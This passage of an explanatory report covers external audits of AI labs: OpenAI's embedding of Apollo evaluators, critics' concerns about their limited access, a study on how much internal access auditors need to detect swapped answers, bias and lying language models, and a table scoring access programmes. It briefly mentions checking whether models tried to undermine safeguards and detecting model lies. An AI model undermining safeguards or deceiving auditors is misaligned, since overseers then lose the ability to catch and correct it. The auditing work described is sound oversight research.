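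In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will concentrate on models during training and internal use, where outside scrutiny has been weakest. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice.

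Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it would make the company look bad. Apollo can publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, but it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise.

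Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in an NPR story reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

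A transcript shows what an agent did on 8 July, but the Slack messages between employees matter too, because they might show who approved the restart the day before and whether anybody objected.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much inside access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's internal processing it could see. Inside access mattered most when the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. When measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power. When detecting lies by four large language models, they got most of the benefit of inside access from seeing a single internal layer.

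The swapped-answer task used 1,500 small models, so the exact results may not apply to Mythos or Astra. But they support giving auditors inside access whenever a company might have a reason to hide something. The researchers didn't vary access to logs, documents or interviews, so the results don't show how much those help auditors. Those sources would probably have been more useful for investigating the Medicare break-in.

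### How the programmes score

None of these assessors hears complaints from refused applicants, so they don't fill the gap in appeals. The table shows how the two companies' programmes and the US framework for reviewing new models score on the ten tests drawn from proposals for published rules. "Partly met" means a programme does some of what the test requires, and "unknown" means published information doesn't show whether the test is met. For the companies, the test on expiry covers members who lose access.

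No programme fully meets any test, but programmes rated "partly met" differ widely. On published standards, for example, a testing firm could prepare most of an application to Anthropic from the company's list of evidence, but would have to guess much of what OpenAI wants.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published standards** | **Partly met:** detailed evidence lists, but no list of what counts against applicants | **Partly met:** general factors and account rules, but secret checks | **Unmet:** classified threshold, unpublished framework |
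| **Small applicants** | **Partly met:** small firms can reach Red Team Access; individuals can't | **Partly met:** individuals can apply for Blue but not Red | **Unknown:** no published way to become a trusted partner |
| **Limited grants** | **Partly met:** limits on work and users, but no stated end date | **Partly met:** separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, but no stated end date | **Partly met:** 30-day limit on the government's preview; partners' terms secret |
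| **Deadlines** | **Partly met:** targets for most applications, with no consequence for missing them | **Unmet:** no stated time limit | **Partly met:** 30-day preview, but no limit on the wait for public release |
| **Reasons** | **Unknown:** promises a decision, not an explanation | **Partly met:** explains lapses in account security, but not failed verification | **Unmet:** shares assessments only "as appropriate" |
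| **Appeal** | **Unmet:** the company judges the new application | **Unmet:** Support can't override a decision | **Unknown:** none in the order; the framework is secret |
| **Expiry of restrictions** | **Unmet:** no date for reconsidering a withdrawal | **Unmet:** members must reapply even after fixing the problem | **Unmet:** the June shutdown ended through private negotiation |
| **Secret evidence** | **Unmet:** no independent reviewer | **Unmet:** no independent reviewer of the secret checks | **Unknown:** no procedure published |
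| **Public figures** | **Unmet:** no regular count of applications and refusals | **Unmet:** only "thousands" of members | **Unmet:** no regular count of reviews and outcomes |
| **Consequences** | **Unmet:** none stated if the company breaks its own rules | **Unmet:** an apology for wrongly removed access, but no guaranteed return | **Unknown:** no enforceable rights in the order; the framework is secret |
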